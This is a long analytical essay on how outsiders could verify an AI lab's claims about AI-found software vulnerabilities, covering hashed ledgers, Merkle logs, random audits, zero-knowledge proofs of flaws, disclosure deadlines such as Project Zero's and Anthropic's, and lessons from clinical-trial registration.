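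Posting one more line to the list, a 128-character hash of the whole ledger file, would have made later changes to any entry detectable. Anthropic now prints a checksum of this kind at the bottom of each dashboard snapshot. On Anthropic's own page, the checksum shows only that the figures match a data file from the same day. If an outsider copies it to a mailing list, and the data file includes the ledger, someone could prove it if Anthropic later altered that version.

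A lab can also get its own timestamps. It can pay a timestamping company to sign each hash together with the current time, but readers then have to trust the company. Or it can put the hash into a Bitcoin transaction, whose date nobody can change without redoing an enormous amount of computation. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes the second method, using a tool called OpenTimestamps. It requires the timestamp to be in a separate record that no single authority, including the log's operator, controls. Either kind of timestamp proves only that the hash existed by the day the lab obtained the timestamp, so it can't confirm the ledger's earlier dates.

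Timestamps alone would not stop a lab from quietly dropping an entry. The web uses public logs to solve a similar problem. A careless or dishonest certificate authority, a company that signs websites' certificates, could issue a site's certificate to the wrong person. Major browsers therefore expect authorities to enter certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for any they never requested.

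These logs are append-only: the operator can add entries but can't change or delete them without detection. The operator builds a structure called a Merkle tree by hashing every entry, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating this until a single value, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root, and the operator can give a short proof that the tree behind each new root only adds entries to the previous tree. Proving that one entry is in the tree takes few hashes, and would take 13 for a ledger the size of Anthropic's in November. The operator might still show different roots to different people, so outsiders have to compare the roots they receive.

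Anthropic's ledger would need little change to work this way. The online Landseed Registry already turns each record into sorted JSON much like Anthropic's, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes and records the root externally. Publishing hashes as they arise could reveal how fast a lab's model was finding flaws. The lab could avoid this by publishing one root a day, whether or not there was anything new, because a root doesn't show how many entries it covers.

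An auditor could check what is in the sealed documents by sampling them, which timestamps and logs can't do. The lab would first finalize the ledger and have it timestamped. The auditor would then pick entries using a public random source, such as the next lottery draw, and the lab would open those entries to the auditor in confidence. The lab couldn't prepare good examples in advance because it wouldn't know which entries would be picked, and it couldn't swap documents afterwards because the replacements wouldn't match the hashes.

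A small random sample would be enough to catch a large problem. If a share q of the entries is bad, a random sample of n misses all the bad ones with probability of about (1 − q)^n. With one bad entry in ten, a sample of 30 would miss them all only about 4% of the time. A sample of 200 would estimate a true positive rate near 94% to within three or four percentage points. The same method would work for duplicates and withdrawals, whose contents the public may otherwise never see. An auditor could open 50 of the duplicates and check whether each one matches another finding.

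### Proving a flaw without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof can show the public that a flaw exists while the details remain secret. One party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the simple example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The prover runs it on 2 and 3 and supplies a proof that the program ran correctly and gave 5. The verifier then knows the sum is 5 but can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

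To prove that a vulnerability exists, the prover replaces the adding program with the vulnerable software and a monitor that detects a forbidden event, such as writing outside the memory set aside for a task. The secret input is the attack. The proof shows that the prover knows an input that causes that event in this version of the software.

Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, did this for real programs. Their tool translates software written in C, C++ or Rust into instructions for a very simple imaginary computer. It then turns the run of that computer into a huge set of logical conditions, which only an input that triggers the flaw can satisfy. They tested it on three flaws that the public already knew about and that maintainers had fixed, using a machine with 128 processor cores:

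| Program | Flaw | Steps in the run | Time for the proof | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | Writes outside its memory | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | Writes outside its memory | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, a cryptography library | Leaks users' data (Heartbleed) | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

Heartbleed, a serious 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. The proof reveals an upper limit on the run's length and some information about the types of instruction involved, but it doesn't reveal that the flaw is in the code that handles "heartbeat" messages.

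A day and a half of computing is practical for one important flaw, but not for thousands. The proofs also took skilled labor. Cuéllar and colleagues had to divide the FFmpeg code by hand and, in OpenSSL, mark which data was secret and where it must not go. Memory errors, which account for most of the CVEs on Anthropic's November list, are the easiest flaws to prove because a tool can recognize one in any program. For a flaw like the one in wolfSSL's certificate check, somebody would first have to define in code what counts as a forged certificate. The proofs in *Cheesecloth* are also interactive, so they convince only the verifier who takes part, and each new skeptic would need a separate run.

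A sealed hash also hides which program has the flaw, while this kind of proof reveals it because the verifier has to know which program the proof is about. Anthropic keeps the project's name secret until the disclosure window closes. If someone proved that FFmpeg contains an unpatched memory error, attackers would know where to point their own models. A prover could instead show that one of many programs has a flaw without saying which, but that proof would be harder to produce.

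Others have proposed zero-knowledge proofs for bug bounties. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains how a researcher could prove that a series of transactions would drain funds on a blockchain without revealing the transactions, which somebody else could otherwise copy and use first. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) considers an organizer who plants a bug in software to test the people searching it and must convince them that the bug is there. A zero-knowledge proof would do this before the search begins. A hash commitment is much simpler, but the organizer can open it only after the search ends.

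### Google's proof about quantum attacks

The best-known recent use came from Google in March 2026. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the hardware previously thought necessary. They kept the design of the attack secret and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. Succinct, which makes the software Google used, calls this the first time anyone had responsibly disclosed a new vulnerability this way (*Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat*).

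The proof covers only part of the published result. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the full attack would take minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. According to Symbolic Software (2026), the proof shows that Google has a quantum circuit of the stated size that correctly adds two points on the curve for 9,024 pseudo-random test inputs. The attack repeats this step many times, and the estimates of time and physical qubits depend on ordinary scientific argument about how to combine the steps and how good the hardware will be.

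Within weeks, Trail of Bits, a security company, had forged a proof of a better result. Google's program ran the secret circuit in a simulator and counted its resource-intensive operations, known as Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits found that the program would run an operation with an invalid code number without counting it. The simulator also let a circuit erase information in a way that a real quantum circuit can't. Using these two bugs and heavy optimization, Trail of Bits produced a proof of a circuit with no Toffoli gates, compared with at least 2.1 million in Google's. Google's original verification software accepted it, and nothing in the cryptography distinguished it from a genuine proof.

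Google fixed the bugs, and its estimates still stood. But a verifier who relies on a zero-knowledge proof is trusting the code that defines the statement being proved, and that code can have vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits found the ones in Google's code because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions. If a lab published a proof but kept the checking program private, outsiders would have to trust the lab as much as they did before.

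The secret lasted about two months. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, then published circuits that used slightly more qubits than Google's but fewer Toffoli gates. Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, congratulated Schrottenloher in a post on 1 June. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney recalls that he had wanted to publish such improvements openly, as he had before, but met pushback. Ivezic quotes him as concluding, "We should just publish openly." Gidney argued that announcing a secret solution had drawn attention to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find.

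That argument also applies to software flaws, perhaps with more force now that a model can search a whole project cheaply. Secrecy is still easier to justify for software flaws than it was for Google's circuits, because a maintainer can often fix a flaw within weeks, which removes most of the reason to hide it, while replacing the cryptography in every blockchain will take years. Trail of Bits points out that once a patch is available, a zero-knowledge proof can persuade people that they need to update, but defenders still need the technical details to find out whether someone has already attacked them.

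## Delayed full release: deadlines for publishing the details

A lab that keeps a flaw secret usually promises to publish the details later. If it names no date, nobody can show that it has broken the promise. Secrecy makes sense only while publishing the details would do more harm than good, which is temporary for most flaws. The lab can therefore commit to a date for releasing the details so that outsiders can check them. If it had invented or exaggerated its findings, it would have to either miss that date or release details that exposed the problem.

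The argument fails if the lab can move the date whenever it likes, or if outsiders don't know when the delay began. It also assumes that publication becomes safe after a predictable time, which is only roughly true of software. A team at Google has dealt with these problems for more than a decade.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, much of it made by other companies. Its researchers used to let each vendor choose when the details came out. Google Project Zero (2019) says that many fixes then took over six months and some never came. The team now publishes the details 90 days after it reports a flaw, even if there is no fix. A vendor can get 14 more days only if it commits to releasing a fix in that time. Since 2021, the team has also waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing, so that users can install it.

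Project Zero's figures cover 1,927 flaws from February 2015, when the extension began, to July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and 238 (12%) during the extension. The other 60 (3%) became public without a patch. The team has made further exceptions for only 10 of about 2,100 reports, and it lists each one with the number of days. The longest, at 216 days, was for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

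Project Zero's deadline probably helped speed up fixes. The team says one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the regularity of its security updates. It doesn't name either vendor, though, and software companies had other reasons to speed up in those years. Many of its reports go to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Samsung, which can pay people to fix bugs, so a deadline may work less well when the people fixing them are volunteers.

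In July 2025 the team began a trial of publishing the vendor, product, report date and deadline for each flaw within about a week of reporting it. Willis (2025) explains that the main purpose is to alert companies that build on the affected product, because they are often slow to pass fixes on to their own users. The published dates also let outsiders see a missed deadline as it happens.

Outsiders can see several missed deadlines in Google Project Zero's table of 3 November 2026, which includes 46 reports from 2026 whose 90-day deadline had passed. Vendors had closed 37 of these on time and three more within the following 14 days. Six were still open, although one was only two days late. Five of the six concern Google's own Pixel and Android products, and the two oldest had been open for 231 days. The team is publishing evidence against its own employer, which is a good reason to believe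 the rest of the table.

### When publication stops being harmful

A patch can take a long time to reach users after its release. Project Zero's table has a column for the first date on which a user's device was known to have the fix, and the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports. Even a well-funded team usually can't find out when a fix first reached anybody, so a wait of 30 or 45 days can only be a rule of thumb.

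Keeping a flaw's details secret after a patch protects users less than it seems to, because attackers study patches to work out what the flaw was. For this reason, Project Zero regards a public source code change as usually equivalent to disclosure. Defenders rarely have time for the same analysis, so the secrecy hurts them more than it hurts attackers.

Publishing details before there is a patch is harder to defend. Project Zero argues that releasing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because turning a report into a reliable attack takes a lot of work, and attackers who can do that work have other flaws to use. This argument is weaker for Glasswing. Anthropic said in May that models like Mythos greatly reduce the time and cost of exploiting a flaw. Anthropic also had almost 4,500 reports without a known patch in November, while Project Zero had published 95 unpatched flaws in its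 whole history by July 2025.

AI also weakens the case for secrecy, because if one model can find a flaw, another may find it too. On 16 November, Anthropic gave this as its main reason for shortening its deadlines, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company said it was seeing more flaws being rediscovered but gave no figure, so outsiders can't judge whether 30 days is about right or far too long.

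### Anthropic's old and new deadlines

The new deadlines apply to reports Anthropic sends from 1 January 2027. Older reports keep the old ones.

| | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Medium and low severity | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | About 45 days | About 30 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
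| Wait before involving an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |

Garrity complained in June that the old policy contradicted itself. In one place Anthropic promised details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, and in another it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch. The new policy has the same structure with shorter periods. Anthropic may mean that it will name the flaw first and explain it fully later, but the policy doesn't say which details are due on which date, so outsiders can't hold the company to the earlier one.

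The policy also has many exceptions, and outsiders can detect only some of them:

| Exception | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| 14 more days for a maintainer who is making progress | That an entry is late, but not why |
| Up to 7 more days for a flaw under attack | Something, if others have reported the attacks |
| A pattern that affects many projects at once | Nothing before publication |
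| Critical infrastructure, or a flaw that requires a change to a technical standard | Nothing before publication, because the project's name is secret |
| "Extenuating circumstances" or a compelling security reason | Only what Anthropic chooses to explain |
| A longer or shorter wait after a patch | The length of the wait, once the details are out |
| No human review of the finding | Roughly, because the ledger shows whether an outside firm has rated it |

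Severity now matters more because it determines whether a maintainer has 30 days or 45. When Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer. This is reasonable because Claude's ratings have often been too high, but it means that an overworked maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a flaw as medium. Outsiders usually learn the maintainer's rating only from a published advisory, so until then they may not know which deadline applies.

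The largest exception to the new deadlines could be for AI findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, pointed out that Anthropic didn't say which deadline these findings follow. On the November dashboard, 63% of the reports had gone to maintainers without an outside firm's review. Anthropic's own staff may have checked some of these, but if the proportion stays the same in 2027, more than half of Anthropic's reports could have no stated deadline. Anthropic still says in its policy that a human researcher has generally confirmed every report.

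Anthropic could make its deadlines much easier to check without naming any projects. Until the window closes, Anthropic (2026) doesn't show the date a finding was reported, which is when the window opens. Anthropic could print that date and the deadline next to the hash. Project Zero also names the product, and Willis doesn't expect this to help attackers. That was easier to believe in 2025 than it is now, when the name of a small video decoder with two open reports is a useful hint for anybody with a capable model. A lab therefore has some reason to keep the name secret, but the dates would reveal very little.

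### The overdue findings

On 9 June, less than three weeks after the ledger opened, Garrity counted ten findings that were still secret after more than 90 days. Another 168 would pass the 90-day mark within 30 days. He wrote that the coming month would show whether the ledger was "a genuine commitment or just a footnote".

The ledger wasn't updated that month. Anthropic dates the next update 26 August, 96 days after the ledger opened. If Garrity had the deadlines right, the first ten findings appeared there at least 78 days late and the other 168 at least 48 days late, if they appeared at all. A 14-day extension for each finding wouldn't account for those delays. Some findings may have been less overdue than he thought, because he doesn't say which date he counted from, and counting from discovery would make the deadlines too early. Some maintainers may also have published their own advisories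 in the meantime.

Anthropic's notes list further updates on 2 October and 2 November, so the ledger now changes about once a month. This is too slow for a 30-day deadline, because a finding that came due the day after an update would stay secret for almost twice as long as the policy intends.

Outsiders with old copies of the ledger can test the deadlines without relying on Anthropic's dates. If a copy lists an entry as "disclosed", Anthropic's word for reported to the maintainer, the report must have gone out by the date of that copy. For every entry with that status on 22 May, at least 90 days had therefore passed by 20 August, and for every entry with that status on 26 August, at least 90 days had passed by 24 November. Anyone with both copies can count how many of those entries Anthropic still hasn't opened.

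Anthropic later confirmed the problem in the November announcement, saying that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. It was giving their maintainers 30 more days before it would publish the reports on its dashboard. Zorz noted that these flaws had already remained unpublished past a deadline three times as long as the one Anthropic was about to adopt.

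The announcement doesn't give the number of flaws this concerns, which could be in the hundreds. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports of all severities by 22 May, and by November it knew of patches for only 629 of all the flaws it had ever reported. Duplicates and withdrawals will account for some of the difference. The announcement also doesn't mention overdue findings of medium or low severity.

If Anthropic notified every maintainer on 16 November, the extra time ends on 16 December 2026, though the wording could also mean that publication starts on 1 January. Outsiders will be able to see whether a batch of old flaws appears around then, but not whether the batch is complete. Anthropic could solve this by listing the hashes of the overdue findings now. The hashes are already public, so attackers would learn little from the list except which entries are late.

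There is a reasonable case for the delay, since maintainers were already overloaded and publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws on schedule might have done real damage. The policy allows deadlines to change in such circumstances, but it calls for communicating the change and the reason only "as appropriate". Someone checking the ledger in July couldn't tell whether the delay was protecting users or hiding a bad finding.

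Anthropic may not keep a 30-day deadline more reliably than a 90-day one. It said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only the 75 of 530 reported flaws that already had a patch, and those were probably the quickest to fix. Unless maintainers get much faster, many serious flaws will reach day 30 without a fix in 2027. Anthropic would then have to publish unpatched flaws on a scale that Project Zero never has, or grant so many extensions that the deadline has little effect.

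### The report promised for July

Anthropic also set a deadline for the program as a whole. At the launch on 7 April, it said it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on "the vulnerabilities fixed and improvements made that can be disclosed". The 90 days ended on 6 July.

Outsiders expected a lot from this report. In April, VulnCheck called it "the real tell" and looked forward to a full public accounting of what Glasswing had found and fixed. Ottenheimer (2026), a critic of the program, told company boards to put off any decision that depended on Mythos until 6 July. He contrasted 23,019 reported vulnerabilities with 75 fixes. That comparison is unfair because the first figure includes candidates of every severity, while the second includes only patches for serious flaws.

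Anthropic published its progress report on 22 May, 45 days after the launch, and a post about the program's expansion in June. It does not seem to have published a separate report in July. The May report said that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and that most partners had found hundreds each. It also cited outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. The report did not list what the partners had fixed, and Anthropic set no date for the fuller details it promised.

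Anthropic can fairly say that it kept its promise ahead of the deadline. But it had promised to report only what "can be disclosed", and it decided what that was, so almost any report would have been enough. The promise never included VulnCheck's full accounting. Outsiders could check whether the report was on time, but not whether it contained everything it should have. If Anthropic had promised to publish, for example, the number of partner findings with a patch, readers could have checked in July whether it had done so.

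Partners still have no deadline for publishing their findings. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers only flaws that Anthropic discovers itself. The terms it relaxed in May allow partners to publish but don't require it, according to Quartz (2026). The public instead gets larger totals. The foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) reports that defenders have found more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws with Claude.

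### What a full release should contain

Even if Anthropic published every flaw on time, readers couldn't work out how well the program had done, because published flaws are mostly the program's successes. They also need the final results for a complete batch of reports. The 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May would make a good first batch. Their ordinary waiting periods had all ended by 18 October, allowing 90 days, a 14-day extension, a patch on the last day and 45 days after that. Anthropic could have stated then how many of the reports had led to patches, how many had been rejected by maintainers, how many were duplicates or withdrawn, and how many were still open. These counts would have to add up to 1,596, so readers would notice if a later update changed the total. Under the new policy, the same calculation gives 74 days for serious flaws and 89 for the rest, so a lab could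 publish the results for each batch about three months after it closes.

The release should include reports that did not lead to a fix. When a vendor rejects a report or refuses to fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the details anyway, marks the report "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's response. It says vendors have assessed its reports more carefully as a result. The rule also exposes Project Zero's own mistakes, since anyone can read a rejected report and side with the vendor. A lab has little reason to keep such a report secret, because it is harmless if the software's maintainer is right, and users ought to know about the flaw if the maintainer is wrong.

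Labs should also publish their withdrawn and duplicate entries, which numbered 2,073 on Anthropic's ledger in November. A false alarm is no use to an attacker, and once a finding is public, a duplicate of it is no more dangerous than the finding itself. If Anthropic withdrew an entry only because it had edited the details, it can hold back the old version until it publishes the new one. A list of every extension and missed deadline, with reasons, would take a page or two if exceptions were as rare as Project Zero's.

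An outsider can confirm that one flaw is real with only the version of the code and the steps that trigger the flaw, both of which are in Anthropic's sealed documents. To check claims about the model, outsiders also need to know the lab's methods. The lab would have to publish which projects it scanned, including those where it found nothing, along with the instructions it gave the model, the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. Anthropic already gives some of its scanning tools to qualifying customers who ask for them, but the public can't use these tools to repeat the work.

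With that information, anyone could run a publicly available model on the same code with the same budget and count how many of the same flaws it found. This would test Schneier's assertion that Mythos is no better at finding flaws than other models. The comparison would need a model whose training ended before the flaws became public, since a newer model's training data might include them.

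## Registering a program's measures in advance, as clinical trials do

A lab that publishes every detail on schedule still chooses which results to headline after seeing them. It can report on the projects where its model did best, or lead with whichever measure came out well. Readers will then get too good an impression of the program, even if every number is accurate and every link leads to a real flaw. Medical researchers have had this problem for decades, and they address it through registration. Before a trial starts, they state publicly what they will measure and which measure they will use to judge whether the treatment works.

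### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" for researchers' tendency to publish positive results much more readily than negative ones. By the usual statistical standard, a useless treatment passes about one test in 20 by chance. In Rosenthal's worst case, as Sparks (2009) recounts in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, journals contain only the 5% of studies that passed by chance, while the other 95% remain unpublished in researchers' file drawers.

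Choosing the measure afterwards has much the same effect within a single trial. If researchers test a useless drug on ten unrelated measures, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) that at least one looks like a success, and they can then call that one the main measure.

Outsiders usually can't see what is in the drawer, but Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, found a way to look. Drug companies had to register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they meant to use in an application to sell a drug, along with the exact methods. Later they had to send the FDA the results. Its files therefore showed which trials had taken place and which measure each company had chosen beforehand. Turner and colleagues compared the files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients,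 to the articles in medical journals:

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The articles covered 51 trials and reported 48 of them (94%) as positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of the 74 trials positive. In the 11 articles that disagreed with the FDA, the planned main measure had shown no significant benefit, and each article replaced it with a result that had. Nine of the 11 omitted the planned result.

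The drugs' average effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files, though the files still showed a benefit. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies hadn't submitted the missing trials or the journals had rejected them.

The companies had registered all 74 trials, but only with the FDA. For eight of the 12 drugs, Turner's team had to get paper copies of the FDA's reviews from colleagues who had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. Registration protected the FDA from selective reporting but did very little for doctors, who couldn't easily consult the files.

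### How public registration works

Several scandals over withheld results led to a public system for registering clinical trials. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) mentions one from 2004, when GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over allegations that it had suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children.

The same year, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it publicly by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that started enrolling after 1 July 2005. The editors had no legal power over researchers, who nonetheless had a reason to comply because they need to publish.

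Most American trials use ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry run by the US government. An entry gives the trial's purpose and design, who can take part, and the primary and secondary outcomes (the main and additional measures). Researchers can change an entry, but the registry keeps the old versions, so a reader can look up what they had planned before the trial began.

A 2007 US law added a deadline for reporting results. For many trials, the sponsor (the organization in charge) must enter the results in the registry within a year of the last patient's final visit for the main measure, whether or not the treatment worked. Sponsors can apply for a delay if the product isn't on the market yet. Detailed rules about which trials the law covers took effect only in 2017. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day the results are overdue.

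Clinical trials are not always registered in time. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) examined 1,091 trials that finished collecting their main data between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance, and 46% had results in the registry.

### Fewer successes after registration

Evidence on the effect of registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). It examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

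Over those decades, ordinary heart care also improved, so a new treatment had more to compete with, and the institute became more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show that registration caused the drop. Another reason for doubt is that funding for 18 of the 25 later trials on their list began before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of those researchers must have registered partway through. Registering then would still have limited their choices if they hadn't yet seen the results.

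A comparison within the 25 later trials avoids most of these problems. Twelve of the trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose the main measure afterwards, they could have announced a success in almost half of these trials, which is not far below the rate before 2000.

Reporting of antidepressant trials also improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the earlier study for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs, and exaggerated the drugs' effect by about half as much as before. There were only 15 negative trials, but the details fit the idea that registration helps. Five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone,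 never reached a journal, and Turner and colleagues list no public registry number for any of them. Every negative trial with a number reached a journal, although two were published with significant results that the FDA had not found. The vilazodone trials may simply have predated the editors' rule.

### COMPare and the journals

Registration makes it possible to catch a switched measure, but someone has to compare the published results with the original plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015, using plans from before each trial started. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines under which authors report every planned outcome and declare any changes.

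They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials (87%). This figure overstates the problem, because leaving out one secondary outcome was enough to count, and the average trial had planned 12. But the articles correctly reported only 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the trials' main measures, and 13 trials left out at least one completely. The articles also included 365 undeclared outcomes that weren't in the plans, more than five per trial.

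Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one. *JAMA* said it carefully checked articles for discrepancies with the registry, though 11 of its 13 trials had needed a letter. The *New England Journal* said any interested reader could compare an article with the registry. That was true, but the comparison took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial.

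Under CONSORT, researchers may change their measures if they say so, and COMPare counted every declared change as correct reporting. The rule already addresses a fair objection from editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, that a plan is "not an altar at which to worship" because a measure that seemed sensible at the start can turn out to be a poor one. Researchers had declared only about 14% of the outcomes they added.

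COMPare's work was easy to check because the team put its coding of every trial online. Feedback from readers and journals revealed two errors among 756 discrepancies.

### Missed deadlines and missing fines

The deadline for reporting results has had a similar history. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined all 4,209 trials they could identify as due to report by September 2019 under the detailed rules. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of the trials, and on time or late for 63.8%. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but they found no record of any.

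Sponsors sometimes report late for reasons other than hiding a bad result. Drug and device companies, which have the most to gain from burying one, were more likely to report on time than universities and hospitals. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its trials on time. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few, probably because they had staff who handled the paperwork. An AI lab that publishes late may also just be disorganized. Outsiders can rarely tell, which is a good reason to penalize lateness whatever the cause.

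The FDA has recently become more active, announcing in April 2026 that it had reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers to submit their results. The reminders concerned more than 3,000 trials, according to ECA Academy's *FDA Calls for Disclosure of Clinical Trial Results*. In the FDA's analysis, 29.6% of the trials that probably fell under the law had no results. This is lower than the 36% in DeVito and colleagues' data, but the figures may not be comparable because, as the law firm King & Spalding pointed out, the FDA didn't say which years it had examined.

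Penalties remain rare. By April, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed no fines for any of the eight formal notices. The agency sent two more letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that after a campaign group petitioned the agency, it agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to commit to fines.

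Outsiders have taken over some of the checking. In *How to Get All Trials Reported*, Goldacre (2015) called for audits and individual accountability. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford now runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that names overdue trials and their sponsors and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. The institute was still updating the site in November 2026.

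Registration can have some effect even without someone to compare the entry with the report and penalize breaches. Almost two thirds of the trials in DeVito and colleagues' study had results although nobody had paid a fine, and many sponsors submitted just before the deadline, so the deadline itself had some effect. But the rest had no results, and most of the articles COMPare checked contained undisclosed departures from a public plan. Careful sponsors will probably keep to a registered plan without supervision, but readers need both the comparison and the penalty because they can't tell in advance which sponsors are careful.

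### An entry for a vulnerability-finding program

An AI lab could register a round of scanning in about a page. The entry below is for an imaginary program, and all its numbers and dates are invented.

| Field | Example | What the lab could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One named version, with its tools and a limit of 50 runs per project | Pool the results of several models, or search much harder with the new one |
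| Projects | 1,000, drawn at random from a list of 20,000 widely used ones | Leave out projects where the model did badly |
| Findings to report | The ten that the model rates most serious in each project, all sent by 31 May 2027 | Stop when the figures look good |
| Counting rule | One flaw counts once; duplicates and flaws already known don't count as confirmed | Choose the definition that gives the best figure |
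| Who confirms | The maintainer; no verdict within 90 days counts as unconfirmed | Choose the most generous judge |
| Who rates severity | The maintainer, or an outside firm if the maintainer gives no rating | Use the model's own ratings |
| Main measures | Share of reported findings confirmed as vulnerabilities; number of high and critical flaws patched within 90 days of the report | Lead with whatever went well |
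| Report date | 30 September 2027, for all 1,000 projects | Wait for better news |

The rule for counting successes may matter most. The success rate for curl's 45 reports was 11% or 91%, depending on the definition. A lab that chooses the definition after seeing the verdicts can make the same results look weak or excellent.

Some of these rules are debatable. Counting a maintainer's silence as "unconfirmed" puts the lab at a disadvantage, since many maintainers are too busy to answer. The lab could instead have an outside firm judge the unanswered reports, or count only the reports that received a verdict when calculating the share confirmed. Either alternative is defensible if the lab chooses it before the verdicts arrive, and the lab can publish the other figure as a secondary measure.

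Time limits need the same care. COMPare treated a measure taken at a different time as a different outcome, and in one case *New England Journal* editors confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it. "Patched within 90 days" is just as ambiguous unless the lab says whether the 90 days start with the discovery of the flaw or the report to the maintainer.

Glasswing's 90-day promise included a date but no measures. With an entry like this one, readers would have known which two numbers to look for.

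### A thousand projects and the best hundred

A registered list of projects protects readers against a kind of selection that they can't detect from the findings alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab scans 1,000 projects and sends each maintainer ten findings, and that maintainers confirm 40% of them overall. For simplicity, suppose also that the model is equally good on every project, so any differences between projects are due to luck.

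Luck will produce quite large differences. Typically, about two projects will have nine confirmed findings out of ten, 11 will have eight, 42 will have seven, and more than a hundred will have six. If the lab reports on the best 100 projects, it gets this:

| Projects | Findings | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| Best 100 | 1,000 | 670 | 67% |
| Other 900 | 9,000 | 3,330 | 37% |

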